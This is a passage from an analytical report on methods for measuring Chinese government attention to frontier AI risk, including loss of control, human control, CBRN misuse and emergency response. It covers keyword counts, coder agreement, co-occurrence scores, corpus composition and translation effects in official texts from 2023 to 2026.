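The documents also came from different kinds of author in the two countries.

| Issuer | Chinese documents | Chinese quotes | US documents | US quotes |
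|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 13 | 115 | 3 | 22 |
| Communist Party bodies | 3 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| State executive bodies | 11 | 57 | 9 | 161 |
| Legislature | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Others | 3 | 44 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 30 | 241 | 14 | 189 |

Companies supplied 48% of the Chinese quotes, while the state and the Party together supplied 34%. The executive branch supplied 85% of the American quotes, and much of the evidence comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The comparison is therefore largely between Chinese companies and the American government. Siddiqui and colleagues justify including companies by arguing that they influence policy and show how rules work in practice. Including them is reasonable for planning dialogues, but it makes the totals a poor guide to what Chinese officials write.

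The authors then rated how far the two countries' understanding of each risk overlapped. They rated the overlap "strong" if most or all of the material agreed, "moderate" if there was some agreement alongside important differences, and "weak" if most of the evidence pointed to different understandings. The overlap was strong for user transparency and reliability, moderate for dangerous capabilities, robustness, bias, interpretability and cybersecurity, and weak for privacy.

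These ratings measure agreement, not attention. Two governments could be rated "strong" on biological weapons after writing one sentence each, or "weak" after writing about them at length from opposed positions. The category of dangerous capabilities also covers nearly all of frontier risk and some other risks, since it includes CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, persuasion, autonomy and self-replication.

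Siddiqui and colleagues' discussion of this category is more informative than their rating of it. They see "quite strong overlap" on CBRN risks but say Chinese documents mention them less often than American ones. A TC260 standard referred to the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons, but a later draft dropped the reference. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-affiliated institute, includes hazardous chemicals among the more than 20 items it tests models for, but classes them as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. A coder counting mentions would record this test as attention to frontier risk, although the institute's concern may be content control.

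The study found some Chinese concern about autonomy, self-replication and the evasion of human oversight, and far more discussion of these risks in the United States. This is probably its most relevant result for frontier risk, and it is based on documents collected by April 2024, before TC260 published the first edition of its safety framework.

### Why agreement with Concordia AI is weak confirmation

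Siddiqui and colleagues took their government documents from Digital Policy Alert, a database that tracks digital regulation around the world, and from Concordia AI's 2023 report on AI safety in China. Concordia AI had chosen its documents for their bearing on safety, so a Chinese plan that promoted AI and ignored its dangers would be less likely to appear in the report and reach the coders. If the coders find safety concerns in the report's documents, that result partly reflects how Concordia AI chose them.

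The coding itself was separate work by different people using different categories, so where the coders and Concordia AI agree on what a particular standard requires, each supports the other. But if both report that Chinese documents show growing or widespread concern about safety, this counts as little more than one observation. The tables in Siddiqui and colleagues' paper break the documents down by issuer, not by where the researchers found them, so readers can't tell how much the overlap matters. Recoding only the documents listed in Digital Policy Alert would test this with fairly little work.

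Collections of quotations have the same weakness. Wasil and Durgin quote Chinese scientists five times, and they cite the website Chinese Perspectives on AI Safety for four of those quotations. MIRI's footnotes credit that website to Concordia AI. Both publications use its page on Yi Zeng for his comparison between how a superintelligence would see humans and how humans see ants. Someone who read both might count that comparison as two findings.

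The field is also small. Jeffrey Ding, who commented on Concordia AI's first edition in the press, co-wrote the paper by Siddiqui and colleagues. In it, they thank Singer, Elmgren and Guest, who wrote the Carnegie article on China's AI safety association, and Jason Zhou, who shares a name with a co-author of Concordia AI's 2024 edition. These ties are not improper, and comments from specialists usually improve a paper, but similar conclusions in several publications may reflect one conversation among a few dozen people.

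### Whether two coders would agree

Coding involves judgement, so readers need to know whether another coder would have reached the same result. In Siddiqui and colleagues' study, coders flagged uncertain cases for the team, an editor reviewed samples from across the corpus, and two authors independently rated each case of overlap before settling their disagreements by discussion. The team chose not to calculate a formal measure of agreement, relying instead on expertise and joint review, and acknowledged that the coding was interpretive. The discussions probably improved the ratings, but readers cannot tell how reliable a rating such as "moderate" is without knowing how often the two authors initially disagreed.

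A raw percentage would not be enough for frontier risk, because the risk is rare in most texts. Suppose two people code 100 passages, each marks five as being about loss of control, and they choose two of the same passages. They agree on those two and on the 92 that neither marked, which makes 94%. That sounds excellent, yet they disagree about most of the passages that matter. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for agreement by chance:

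κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two people who each marked five passages at random would agree 90.5% of the time on average. Kappa is therefore (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Many researchers would want a figure about twice as high before trusting the codes.

Coders could reasonably disagree about whether a passage counts as attention to frontier AI risk. For example, China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists "artificial intelligence security" incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) infer from this that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic AI risks, meaning at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage.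 One coder might accept that inference because of the other entries in the list. Another might answer that the list also includes network data security, that "security" here is presumably *anquan*, and that the entry doesn't specify the size of the harm. A written rule could settle the matter in advance, for example by counting only passages that name a severe harm.

### What machines have coded

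Machines can process many more texts than people can and apply the same procedure every time, but they can also repeat the same error throughout. The largest project of this kind covers AGORA. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, an announcement from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports that researchers compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, then used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify more than 950 documents. The announcement gives no figure for how closely the model and the reviewers agreed.

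The model scored each document on 24 kinds of risk. According to *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026), a score of 1 means no mention, 2 means a brief mention of a few sentences at most, and 3 means clear, specific references over multiple sentences. With six test documents, the reviewers could check the model's judgement on each risk only six times. If biological weapons came up in only one of them, the reviewers learned almost nothing about how well the model recognises the subject.

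MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the project with the Georgetown centre, warns that the model tends to report that a text covers a risk when the text merely contains language about governance. This would be a serious fault in coding Chinese diplomatic texts, which consist largely of such language. The pilot also listed "governance failure" among the most covered risks, but MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* notes that the model's interpretation of this category was too poor for the result to be usable. A version based on data from March 2026 covers more than 1,000 documents, and MIT AI Risk Initiative says a systematic validation study is still under way.

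Most documents in the project are American. AGORA also concentrates on laws, regulations and standards, so it would leave out most of China's speeches and UN statements even with better coverage of the country. The three-point scale can also miss changes between short texts, since a speech with one sentence on loss of control in 2023 and a speech with three in 2026 would both score 2. A technical framework of more than a hundred pages could easily reach 3 on most items on the list.

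Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, took a different approach and measured which words appear near each other in official texts from the EU, the United States and China between 2023 and 2025. Their Chinese corpus includes the Global AI Governance Initiative together with domestic rules. A program slid a window of 15 words along each text and recorded which terms fell inside it together. For each pair of terms *x* and *y*, it calculated a score called normalised pointwise mutual information:

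NPMI = ln[p(x,y) / (p(x) × p(y))] / −ln p(x,y)

Here p(x) is the share of windows that contain *x*, and p(x,y) is the share that contain both terms. The score is 0 if the terms appear together as often as expected by chance and 1 if they never appear apart.

In the Chinese texts, the term closest to *anquan* was "stability" (0.242), followed by "evaluation" and "rights/interests". The term closest to "safety" was "health" in the EU texts and "robustness" in the American texts. Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use similar words for different things, and that *anquan* is "operationally synonymous with the maintenance of social order".

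The published counts support that conclusion much less strongly than the ranking suggests. "Stability" appears in 135 windows, and 128 of them also contain *anquan*. But *anquan* appears in 2,294 windows, so fewer than 6% of them contain "stability". If the window moves forward one word at a time, each use of a word normally falls inside 15 windows, so 135 windows represent about nine uses of "stability". "Basis" and "level" are also among the 20 nearest terms, and each appears in 30 windows, which represent about two uses.

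The scores also imply that the Chinese texts contain roughly 6,200 windows, which would put *anquan* in about 37% of them. A word that common will appear near almost any other word. Nine uses of one word are weak evidence for the broader claim that Chinese officials link *anquan* to social order, though the claim may still be right, since the content rules also support it.

No frontier-risk term such as *shikong* is among the 20 nearest neighbours of *anquan*. The texts may still discuss loss of control, because the method ranks terms by how closely they are associated with *anquan*, and a passage on loss of control need not use that word. The corpus also seems to lean towards domestic regulation. "Generated content", "labelling" and "identifiers" are among the most central terms in the Chinese network, possibly because much of the text comes from rules on labelling AI output.

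A broader quantitative study, by Wang, Zhang, Xiao and Liang (2025), applied a topic model to 139 AI policies from China, the EU and the United States, according to *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026). A topic model groups words that tend to occur in the same documents and estimates how much of each document belongs to each group. *Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis* (2025) summarises the study's result as significant differences in priority areas. The method could in principle measure the share of text about frontier risk, but a subject that occupies only a few sentences per document rarely forms its own group and is usually absorbed into a larger one on security or governance.

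Two studies score the design of Chinese policies with a checklist method called policy model consistency. *Structural consistency in AI governance* (Zhang, Zhang and Wang, 2026) applies it to 54 central-level policies issued between 2016 and 2025. *Quantitative evaluation of China's artificial intelligence policies* (Liu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) compares Chinese policies with European and American ones. Because the method assesses design, a policy could score well without mentioning catastrophe.

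*What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) analyses 13 international instruments published between January 2018 and August 2025, none of which is a Chinese initiative. Eight come from EU bodies and the rest from the OECD, the G20, UNESCO, the UN and the Council of Europe. China belongs to some of these organisations and contributed to some of the texts.

Few of these studies test for change over time. *A Study on the Dynamic Governance Mechanism of Digital Publishing* combines topic modelling with a breakpoint test, which looks for the moment when a series shifts to a new level. It reports a structural shift in policy agendas and attributes it to generative AI. Its corpus has 48 policy documents from China, Europe and the United States over ten years, or about five a year across all three. With so few texts, one long document can create or hide a break.

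## Keyword counts in China's main international AI texts, 2023 to 2026

Counting words is probably the easiest way to measure attention, and the easiest for others to repeat. An analyst has to choose the texts, the words, the language version and what to divide the counts by. China's main international AI texts are short, so a small example can show all four choices, and readers can check the figures by hand.

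### Choosing the texts

The example starts with four official texts, one for each year from 2023 to 2026. Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in a speech at the Belt and Road Forum on 18 October 2023, according to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023). The full text, *Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023), is dated 20 October. China's ambassador then sent it to the UN Secretary-General with the *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (United Nations, 2023). An analyst collecting texts from official websites could easily count this one document three times.

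The other three texts come from WAIC. The conference issued the *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office, 2024) on 4 July 2024 and the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) on 26 July 2025. Xi gave his speech there on 17 July 2026.

Official lists of China's main contributions don't follow the one-text-a-year pattern used here, and they differ from each other. In a submission to a UN panel on science and technology in November 2025, China (2025) reprinted the Initiative, the Declaration, the Action Plan and one more text, the AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All of September 2024. Eight months later, Xi's list of China's contributions since the Initiative included the capacity-building plan and a newer initiative called "AI Plus", but left out the Shanghai Declaration and the Global AI Governance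 Action Plan. A corpus based on Xi's list would omit two of the four texts in this example.

More texts also appeared as the period went on. For 2025, Yao and colleagues list the AI Plus initiative and an initiative on open-source AI alongside the Action Plan. The 2026 conference produced at least four candidates. Two were Xi's speech and a summary of the meeting, which Jiemian published in full as *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026). Another was the internet regulator's initiative on AI agents, which covers common standards, infrastructure, data protection and safety measures, according to CADE's *China proposes global cooperation initiative for AI agents* (2026). The fourth was the economic planners' action plan, which has measures in eight areas, including data, computing power and open-source development, according to the Shanghai government's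 *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). With this much more text, raw counts of almost any risk term would tend to rise.

The example adds the chair's statement to the original four texts because the statement is the closest 2026 counterpart to the Declaration and the Action Plan, which came out of the same conference. It leaves out the APEC meetings that China chaired in 2026 and everything issued after July, so it can't show whether other officials took up Xi's wording.

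### Language, keywords and denominators

The usual measure is a rate:

rate per 10,000 = 10,000 × hits ÷ length of the text

Length means characters in Chinese and words in English, so rates in the two languages are not comparable. Xi's speech has about 1,900 Chinese characters and uses *shikong* (失控, loss of control) once, a rate of 5.3 per 10,000 characters. The official English version has about 1,370 words and uses "loss of control" once, a rate of 7.3 per 10,000 words. The English rate is more than a third higher for the same clause in the same speech. An analyst who used Chinese texts for the early years and English ones for the later years would find an increase caused entirely by the change of language.

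The choice of keywords can cause larger errors. A search for CBRN risks using 核, which means "nuclear" in many compounds, or 生物, "biological", produces hits in all four Chinese texts, but none of them refers to weapons. In the Initiative and the Declaration, 核 is part of a word meaning "reviewed", and in Xi's speech it is part of "core industries". In the Initiative, the Declaration and the Action Plan, 生物 is part of "biodiversity". Longer terms such as 核武器 (nuclear weapons) and 生物武器 (biological weapons) avoid these false hits but would miss a warning about "dangerous pathogens".

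These texts are so short that a single hit produces a high rate, and the shorter the text, the higher the rate. The lengths below are hand counts of the Chinese texts, rounded to the nearest 50. They exclude titles and punctuation, and a number such as 2030 counts as one character.

| Text | Approximate length in characters | Rate per 10,000 from one hit |
|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | 1,400 | 7.1 |
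| Shanghai Declaration, 2024 | 1,650 | 6.1 |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan, 2025 | 2,350 | 4.3 |
| Xi's speech, 2026 | 1,900 | 5.3 |

The Initiative and Xi's speech each contain the same clause once, 确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下, "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Its rate is 7.1 in the Initiative and 5.3 in the speech, about a quarter lower, because the speech also covers other topics, such as steam engines, training places and weather warnings. The lower rate is therefore not evidence that Xi cared less about human control.

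The other common measure is the share of documents with at least one hit:

document share = documents with at least one hit ÷ all documents

Measuring the share of documents that mention a term prevents one repetitive document from dominating the result, and it suits rare terms better than a rate does. But a passing phrase counts as much as a whole chapter, and if a year has one document, the share can only be 0% or 100%.

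### Six subjects in five texts

The next table is an illustration made for this report, not a published finding. It records whether each text explicitly mentions each of six subjects. The results are based on the Chinese versions of the first four texts and the English version of the chair's statement. Near equivalents don't count. For example, a text that warns of misuse by terrorists gets a "no" for CBRN misuse unless it also mentions a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear danger.

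| Subject | Wording required | Initiative, Oct 2023 | Declaration, Jul 2024 | Action Plan, Jul 2025 | Xi's speech, Jul 2026 | Chair's statement, Jul 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | 人类控制, "human control" | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | 失控, "loss of control" | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| CBRN misuse | Any CBRN weapon or material, as a danger from AI | No | No | No | No | No |
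| Catastrophic or existential harm | 灾难, 生存风险, or "catastrophic", "existential" | No | No | No | No | No |
| Testing | 测试, "testing", of AI or its risks | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Emergency response | 应急, "emergency response", to AI risks | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A less strict coder could reasonably change three of these answers to "yes". The Shanghai Declaration doesn't use the phrase "human control", but it refers to "human decision-making and supervision" in a sentence about using AI to prevent AI risks. The Initiative calls for "rapid and effective response" without using the word "emergency". Its opening also says that AI governance "bears on the future of humanity", which someone might count as a reference to existential harm, though the sentence doesn't mention any harm. With all three changes, the Action Plan would be the only text without a reference to human control,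 and references to emergency response would no longer first appear in 2025.

The table counts the two identical clauses on human control as one hit each, but only the Initiative gives AI developers the responsibility for that control. The subject of its sentence is "R&D entities", whereas Xi's Chinese sentence names no one.

### What changes and what stays the same

The clearest change is the term *shikong* (loss of control), which appears in Xi's 2026 speech and in none of the other four texts. In DigiChina's forum, Rebecca Arcesati called it Xi's first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI. She noted that he had already warned about loss of control at a Politburo study session in January, but in a discussion of future technologies in general.

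The mention of human control in 2026 was a return to the wording of the 2023 Initiative. The Declaration and the Action Plan had left it out, so someone whose corpus began in 2024 would report it as a new concern. *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI* (Zhang, 2023) called for human control three months before the Initiative, so adding it to the corpus would strengthen the case for continuity.

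The term "emergency response" first appears in 2025 and is in all three texts from then on. The Action Plan proposes developing emergency response to AI safety risks, Xi listed it with laws, monitoring and early warning, and the chair's statement also calls for crisis management "on a global scale". This is the most consistent trend in the table, although two of the three texts came out of the same conference in the same week.

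Mentions of testing go in the opposite direction. 测试 occurs once in the Initiative, twice in the Declaration, once in the Action Plan and not at all in Xi's speech. The rates per 10,000 characters are 7.1, 12.1, 4.3 and 0, which would look like a collapse on a chart but don't show that China lost interest in testing AI. Xi called for "technological monitoring", which might count under a broader rule, and a leader's speech has little room for methods of evaluation. But the chair's statement doesn't mention testing either, and it has 15 numbered points, so lack of space may not be the whole explanation.

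None of the five texts refers to CBRN weapons or to catastrophic or existential harm. The Initiative, the Declaration and the chair's statement warn about terrorists, extremists and organised criminals using AI, but they don't specify what those groups might do with it. The four original texts all use *kekong* (可控, controllable) in some form and support a role for the UN.

Comparing similar documents makes the change in 2026 look smaller. The Declaration, the Action Plan and the chair's statement were all official documents from the same annual conference. None of them contains "loss of control", so the count is zero in 2024, 2025 and 2026. It rises only if Xi's speech is used for 2026 instead of the chair's statement.

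The seventh point of the chair's statement repeats most of what Xi's speech said about risk, including laws, monitoring, warning, emergency response, malicious use and human control, in nearly the same order. But the statement has no equivalent of *shikong*, which appears in the speech's closing passage. The drafters may have thought the phrase unsuitable for a summary of a meeting with delegates from more than 100 countries and international organisations, or they may simply have worked from the speech's paragraph on risk.

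The next point in the chair's statement is probably the most specific passage on frontier risk in any of the five texts, but none of the table's rows count it. It warns that advances in frontier AI could threaten infrastructure in finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport. It asks leading AI companies to develop their models prudently, put guardrails on them, deploy frontier models safely and guard against "systemic risks". A row for frontier models or critical infrastructure would have shown something new in 2026, separate from the words "loss of control". The rows were rightly chosen before the texts were read, but this means that new ways of describing the danger can go uncounted.

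### A falling share of text

The share of text devoted to risk is less encouraging than the number of mentions. In the Shanghai Declaration, the section on maintaining AI *anquan* (safety or security) takes up about 420 of 1,650 characters, or a quarter. The corresponding point in the Action Plan takes up about 220 of 2,350, or 9%. In Xi's speech, the paragraph on risk and control takes up about 140 of 1,900, or 7%. Including his later paragraph on China's own safety policies raises the figure to almost 12%, still less than half the Declaration's.

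This is consistent with a broader finding by Yao and colleagues that since 2025 governments had been promoting development while placing less emphasis on security. But the share is a poor measure of attention to frontier risk in particular. Much of the Declaration's section concerns privacy, disinformation and personal data. The 9% also leaves out safety provisions elsewhere in the Action Plan, such as regular assessments of the AI that public bodies use.

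Between 2024 and 2026, the share of text under a safety heading fell while the number of explicit references to control rose. These findings are compatible because a speech can devote less space to safety in general and still be more direct about one danger. An analyst who reported only one of them could conclude that attention to risk had fallen or risen, depending on which measure they chose.

### Why one mention is weak evidence

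Suppose that nothing changed between 2023 and 2026, and that Chinese drafters had always been equally likely to write *shikong* at any point in a text. The four Chinese texts contain about 7,300 characters in total, and the word occurs once. The chance that this one occurrence would fall in Xi's speech is the speech's share of the total length:

1,900 ÷ 7,300 = 26%

The pattern in the table would therefore appear about one time in four even if attention had not changed, which is too often for most researchers to accept it as evidence of a trend.

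The three earlier texts are also too short for their zeros to rule out an underlying rate as high as the one in 2026. When a word doesn't appear in a sample, a common rule of thumb puts the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its true rate at three divided by the sample size. The earlier texts total about 5,400 characters, so the limit is 3 ÷ 5,400, or 5.6 per 10,000 characters, which is slightly above the rate of 5.3 in Xi's speech.

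These calculations assume that words occur at random, which is clearly wrong for a carefully drafted speech. The careful drafting is a good reason to take Xi's clause more seriously than the arithmetic suggests, but that reason rests on knowledge of how such speeches are written and hardly at all on the count. Xi's other remarks are another reason largely independent of the count. Xiaomeng Lu pointed out in the DigiChina forum that Xi had given more substantial attention to AI safety at a national science and technology conference a few days earlier. That makes it less likely that the wording at WAIC was an accident, although neither that conference nor the January study session is in the corpus.

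The earlier zeros are also weaker evidence because some records are missing. Xi's Politburo speeches are public only in summary, so he may have warned about AI escaping control before 2026 without outsiders learning of it. Arcesati's word "known" is therefore important. A first public mention can mean that a leader has a new worry, or that he has decided to tell foreigners about an old one.

A larger corpus would help only if it contained enough independent texts. Suppose an analyst collected 20 comparable speeches from 2023 and 20 from 2026, and found *shikong* in one of the 2023 speeches and nine of the 2026 speeches. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. But if eight of those nine speeches were by ambassadors repeating Xi's sentence, the nine would reflect far fewer than nine separate decisions to mention the risk. The increase would be good evidence that officials had adopted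 the phrase, but much weaker evidence that each of them had become more worried.

### How a changing mix of documents creates a trend

The average rate of frontier-risk mentions can rise even when the rate for each type of document stays the same. In an invented example, diplomatic texts mention frontier risk 5 times per 10,000 characters and technical documents mention it 30 times, in both years. If technical documents make up a larger share of the texts the analyst finds in the second year, the average rises.

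| Invented example | Characters, year 1 | Hits, year 1 | Characters, year 2 | Hits, year 2 | Rate per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplomatic texts | 20,000 | 10 | 20,000 | 10 | 5 in both years |
| Technical documents | 5,000 | 15 | 30,000 | 90 | 30 in both years |
| Whole corpus | 25,000 | 25 | 50,000 | 100 | 10, then 20 |

Mentions of frontier risk per 10,000 characters double across the whole corpus. A journalist could accurately report this increase even though neither diplomats nor engineers had changed how they write.

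Using the share of documents that mention the risk at least once reduces the problem but does not remove it. Suppose the corpus has ten diplomatic texts each year, four of which mention the risk, plus one technical document in the first year and six in the second, all of which mention it. The share rises from five of 11 (45%) to ten of 16 (63%).

The simplest solution is to report each type of document separately. If a single figure is necessary, the analyst can hold the mix constant. Diplomatic texts made up 80% of the characters in the first year of the example and technical documents 20%. Applying those weights to both years gives the same result each time:

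0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 30 = 10

This concern applies to China's actual output, because its long technical safety frameworks first appeared in 2024. A corpus that began in 2023 would have none in its first year.

Texts about development lower the average instead. The capacity-building plan of September 2024 is mainly about infrastructure, training and data for poorer countries. It mentions testing but not human control, loss of control, CBRN weapons, catastrophe or emergency response. One of the three texts from 2023 to 2025 (the Initiative, the Declaration and the Action Plan) mentions human control, and adding the capacity-building plan would make that one in four. The economic planners' 2026 plan, which has chapters on data and computing power, could similarly lower the figures for that year.

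## How translation, set phrases and genre distort keyword counts

Even with a well-chosen corpus, a keyword search can go wrong inside a single text. It can find passages that have nothing to do with frontier risk, and it can miss passages that do. Two measures describe these errors:

precision = hits that are about the risk ÷ all hits

recall = passages about the risk that the search finds ÷ all passages about the risk

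Searches for *anquan* (安全, safety or security) mostly suffer from low precision, and searches for *shikong* (失控, loss of control) from low recall.

### False hits from *anquan* and *kekong*

The UN's Chinese record of Ambassador Zhang Jun's speech to the Security Council on 18 July 2023 (*S/PV.9381*) contains *anquan* 13 times. Six uses refer to peace between states, strategy or the name of a Chinese diplomatic initiative, and five refer to the safety or security of technology in general. Only two introduce his remarks on keeping AI under human control, so the keyword's precision for frontier risk is 2 ÷ 13, or about 15%.

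The official English version of Zhang's speech uses "safe" or "safety" for *anquan* four times and "security" nine times. An English search for "security" would also find three references to the Security Council, which a Chinese search for *anquan* would miss because the Council's usual abbreviation, 安理会, doesn't contain that word.

A longer search term such as 人工智能安全 ("AI safety" or "AI security") can still match phrases with a different meaning. Chinese has no spaces between words, so the same characters also occur in 确保人工智能安全、可靠、可控, "ensure that AI is safe, reliable and controllable". This phrase appears in *中国根据联大第79/239(2024)号决议就人工智能军事应用机遇和挑战问题提交的文件*, a paper on military AI that the Chinese government submitted to the UN. A program that counts "AI safety" will therefore also count many repetitions of an official formula.

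Even texts that discuss "AI safety" are often about political content. China Media Project describes standards, released by China's internet regulator in March 2025, that require developers to guard against 31 main risks. First on the list are violations of "core socialist values", including threats to national unity and national security. Developers must also keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it at least once a month. One set of sample questions tests whether a model treats advocating human rights as a possible threat to state power, and public art as a possible form of terrorism.

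In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a pledge on 人工智能安全, which the official English version calls "AI safety and security". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment read it as a sign that Chinese developers shared foreign concerns about catastrophic risk. China Media Project replied that ten of the 17 had contributed to the regulator's standards, so they probably understood the term as political security first. That suspicion is reasonable, but a company can filter political content and also worry about cyberattacks. The pledge's provisions are better evidence of what it covers than who signed it.

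Expert reports use *anquan* just as broadly. In ChinAI, Jeffrey Ding translates part of a 2025 report on AI "safety/security" by the state-affiliated China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). The report treats low-quality AI-generated content as a risk of information pollution and notes that the news platform Jinri Toutiao blocked more than 930,000 pieces of it.

Ding also found that CAICT's AI safety benchmark had narrowed. In April 2024 it covered "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity", but the update for the first quarter of 2025 reported only on hallucination. A mention of the benchmark was therefore fair evidence of interest in frontier risk in 2024 but much weaker evidence a year later, although its name hadn't changed.

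*Kekong* (可控, controllable) causes other false hits. In the common phrase 自主可控, "independent and controllable", it usually describes chips or software that China can supply without relying on foreign companies. A paper on semiconductor policy could use the phrase dozens of times. *AI Safety in China #24* has two more examples. In November 2025, China's arms control white paper called for "safe, reliable and controllable military applications" of AI, but Concordia AI's definition of frontier risk excludes military applications. The same month, CAICT rated 15 coding models for risk, and one of its grades was "controllable risk".

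Some false hits come from speakers who don't represent China. The UN's Chinese record of the July 2023 meeting contains 生存风险, "existential risk", in the speeches of Secretary-General António Guterres and Mozambique's representative. UN translators chose the Chinese term in both speeches. The record also includes Yi Zeng's warning about human extinction, which he gave in English as an invited expert. An analyst who treats the whole file as a Chinese government text would wrongly attribute these statements to Beijing.

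### The wild horse and the stop button

Zhang Jun's speech also shows how a search can miss a relevant passage. His "runaway wild horse" is 脱缰的野马 in Chinese, a horse that has slipped its reins, and pressing the stop button is 摁下停止键. He also called for mechanisms to prevent risks 超出人类掌控, "beyond human control". All of this describes loss of control, but the speech doesn't contain *shikong*, and the English version doesn't contain "loss of control".

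A search for 人类控制, the usual Chinese for "human control", would also miss the speech, because Zhang used a different word for control, 掌控. But the official translation uses "human control", so an English search for that phrase would find it.

Comparing Zhang's speech with two texts from 2026 shows the effect on a trend. One is Xi's speech at the World AI Conference. The other is a bilingual statement from March, *Human Primacy Must Be Upheld in Military Applications of AI* (China's Ministry of National Defence, 2026), in which the spokesman Jiang Bin criticised the American military's use of AI and warned that it could lead to 技术失控, "technological runaway".

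| Text | 失控 | "loss of control" | 人类控制 | "human control" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang Jun, July 2023 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Defence ministry, March 2026 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Xi, July 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All three speakers warned that people could lose control of AI. A search for the English phrase "human control" finds all three warnings and shows no change over time. The count for each of the other terms rises from zero in 2023 to one or two texts in 2026.

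The change of vocabulary may still matter. *Shikong* is closer to the language of AI researchers than the wild horse metaphor is, so Xi's use of it could mean that technical advice has reached the leadership. But Chinese officials first warned foreigners about loss of control in 2023, not in 2026, as an analyst might conclude from the count.

Human coders can also miss the passage. In AGORA, the entry for Zhang's speech has two tags for risk factors, "safety" and "security", and four for harms, including discrimination and harm to health. None of the six tags refers to loss of control, although the summary mentions human control of AI systems. A second editor has not yet reviewed the tags and may add one for loss of control.

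### What changes in official translations

The defence ministry published its statement in Chinese and English. In the Chinese version, Jiang warned that 灾难场景, "scenes of disaster", from the film *The Terminator* could become reality. The English version has "a dystopia" instead. A Chinese search for 灾难 (disaster or catastrophe) would find the passage, but an English search for "disaster" or "catastrophe" would not.

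In Chinese, Jiang said that people must take the lead (由人主导) in military uses of AI. The English version also adds a demand that "all relevant weapon systems must be put under human control". The defence ministry's only "yes" for human control in the table comes from this added clause.

Copies of a text can introduce errors in keyword counts. Tencent's news site reposted the ministry's statement below a suggested question for an AI assistant about what real crises AI *shikong* might cause. A program that collected the whole page would count that question as part of the statement.

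Translation can also create an apparent trend when the Chinese stays the same. In July 2023, Zhang said that China wanted to discuss 人工智能安全治理 with other countries, and the official English was "AI security governance". The following year, TC260 used the same eight characters in the title of its framework, but translated them as *AI Safety Governance Framework*. An English search for "AI safety" would miss Zhang's statement and find the framework, so the count would show new attention to safety when only the translation had changed.

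### Whether Li Qiang said "existential"

A summary can include a keyword that the speaker never used. Concordia AI published two summaries of Premier Li Qiang's remarks at Davos on 16 January 2024, and only the one in the May 2024 edition of *The State of AI Safety in China* mentions existential risks.

News reports from the time support the red lines but not the word "existential". AFP's *China premier says 'red line' needed in AI development* (2024) quotes Li as saying that AI must move in a direction "conducive to the progress of humanity", and that there should therefore be a red line. Caixin's *China Premier Says Humans Must Control Machines in AI Development* (2024) reports that he said people must control machines and not the other way round. Both reports describe concern about control, but neither quotes him on threats to humanity's survival.

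The original is hard to check because accounts differ on the setting. AFP reported that Li made the remarks "in a speech", whereas Concordia AI described them as an answer to a question. Trivium China's *LQ on AI at WEF* (2024) also mentions a question-and-answer session, separate from his main address. The prepared address, *李强在世界经济论坛2024年年会开幕式上的特别致辞* (Li, 2024), is easy to find in Chinese and English, but Li said near the start that it was mainly about economic cooperation. An analyst who relied on AFP could look up the address and check the wrong text.

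"Existential" was most likely Concordia AI's word. In the executive summary of the same edition, it used almost the same phrase about Chinese experts, who had discussed "red lines" that AI must not cross to avoid "existential risks". Concordia AI may have reused that wording when describing the premier's answer. A full transcript of Li's answer could show that he said something similar. Without one, a coder should record that he mentioned human control and red lines, but not existential harm.

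### Set phrases as noise or signal

Chinese officials repeat approved wording across many texts. Zhang used 以人为本 ("people-oriented") and 智能向善 ("AI for good") as basic principles in 2023. Both are headings in China's UN paper on military AI (English version: Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security*, 2025). The defence ministry used them together again in March 2026. Each repetition raises a keyword count, even if it reflects no new thinking about the risk.

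Analysts of official language would object that these phrases are informative because they are repeated. Party bodies control important formulas, known as *tifa* (提法), and officials seldom alter them by accident, so a word added to or dropped from a familiar phrase may be a deliberate signal. On this view, deleting set phrases as noise also removes some of the best evidence of a change in policy.

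This objection is a good one, but small changes can also mislead. China's UN paper contains the phrase 确保由人控制相关武器系统, "ensure that people control the relevant weapon systems". The defence ministry's statement has a clause with almost exactly the same meaning in its English version, but not in its Chinese version. An analyst comparing the Chinese texts might take the omission as a softer position on autonomous weapons. However, a translator may have added familiar wording to the English version or worked from a longer draft. Either is more likely than a change of policy, which would mean that the ministry contradicted itself in two versions published on the same page.

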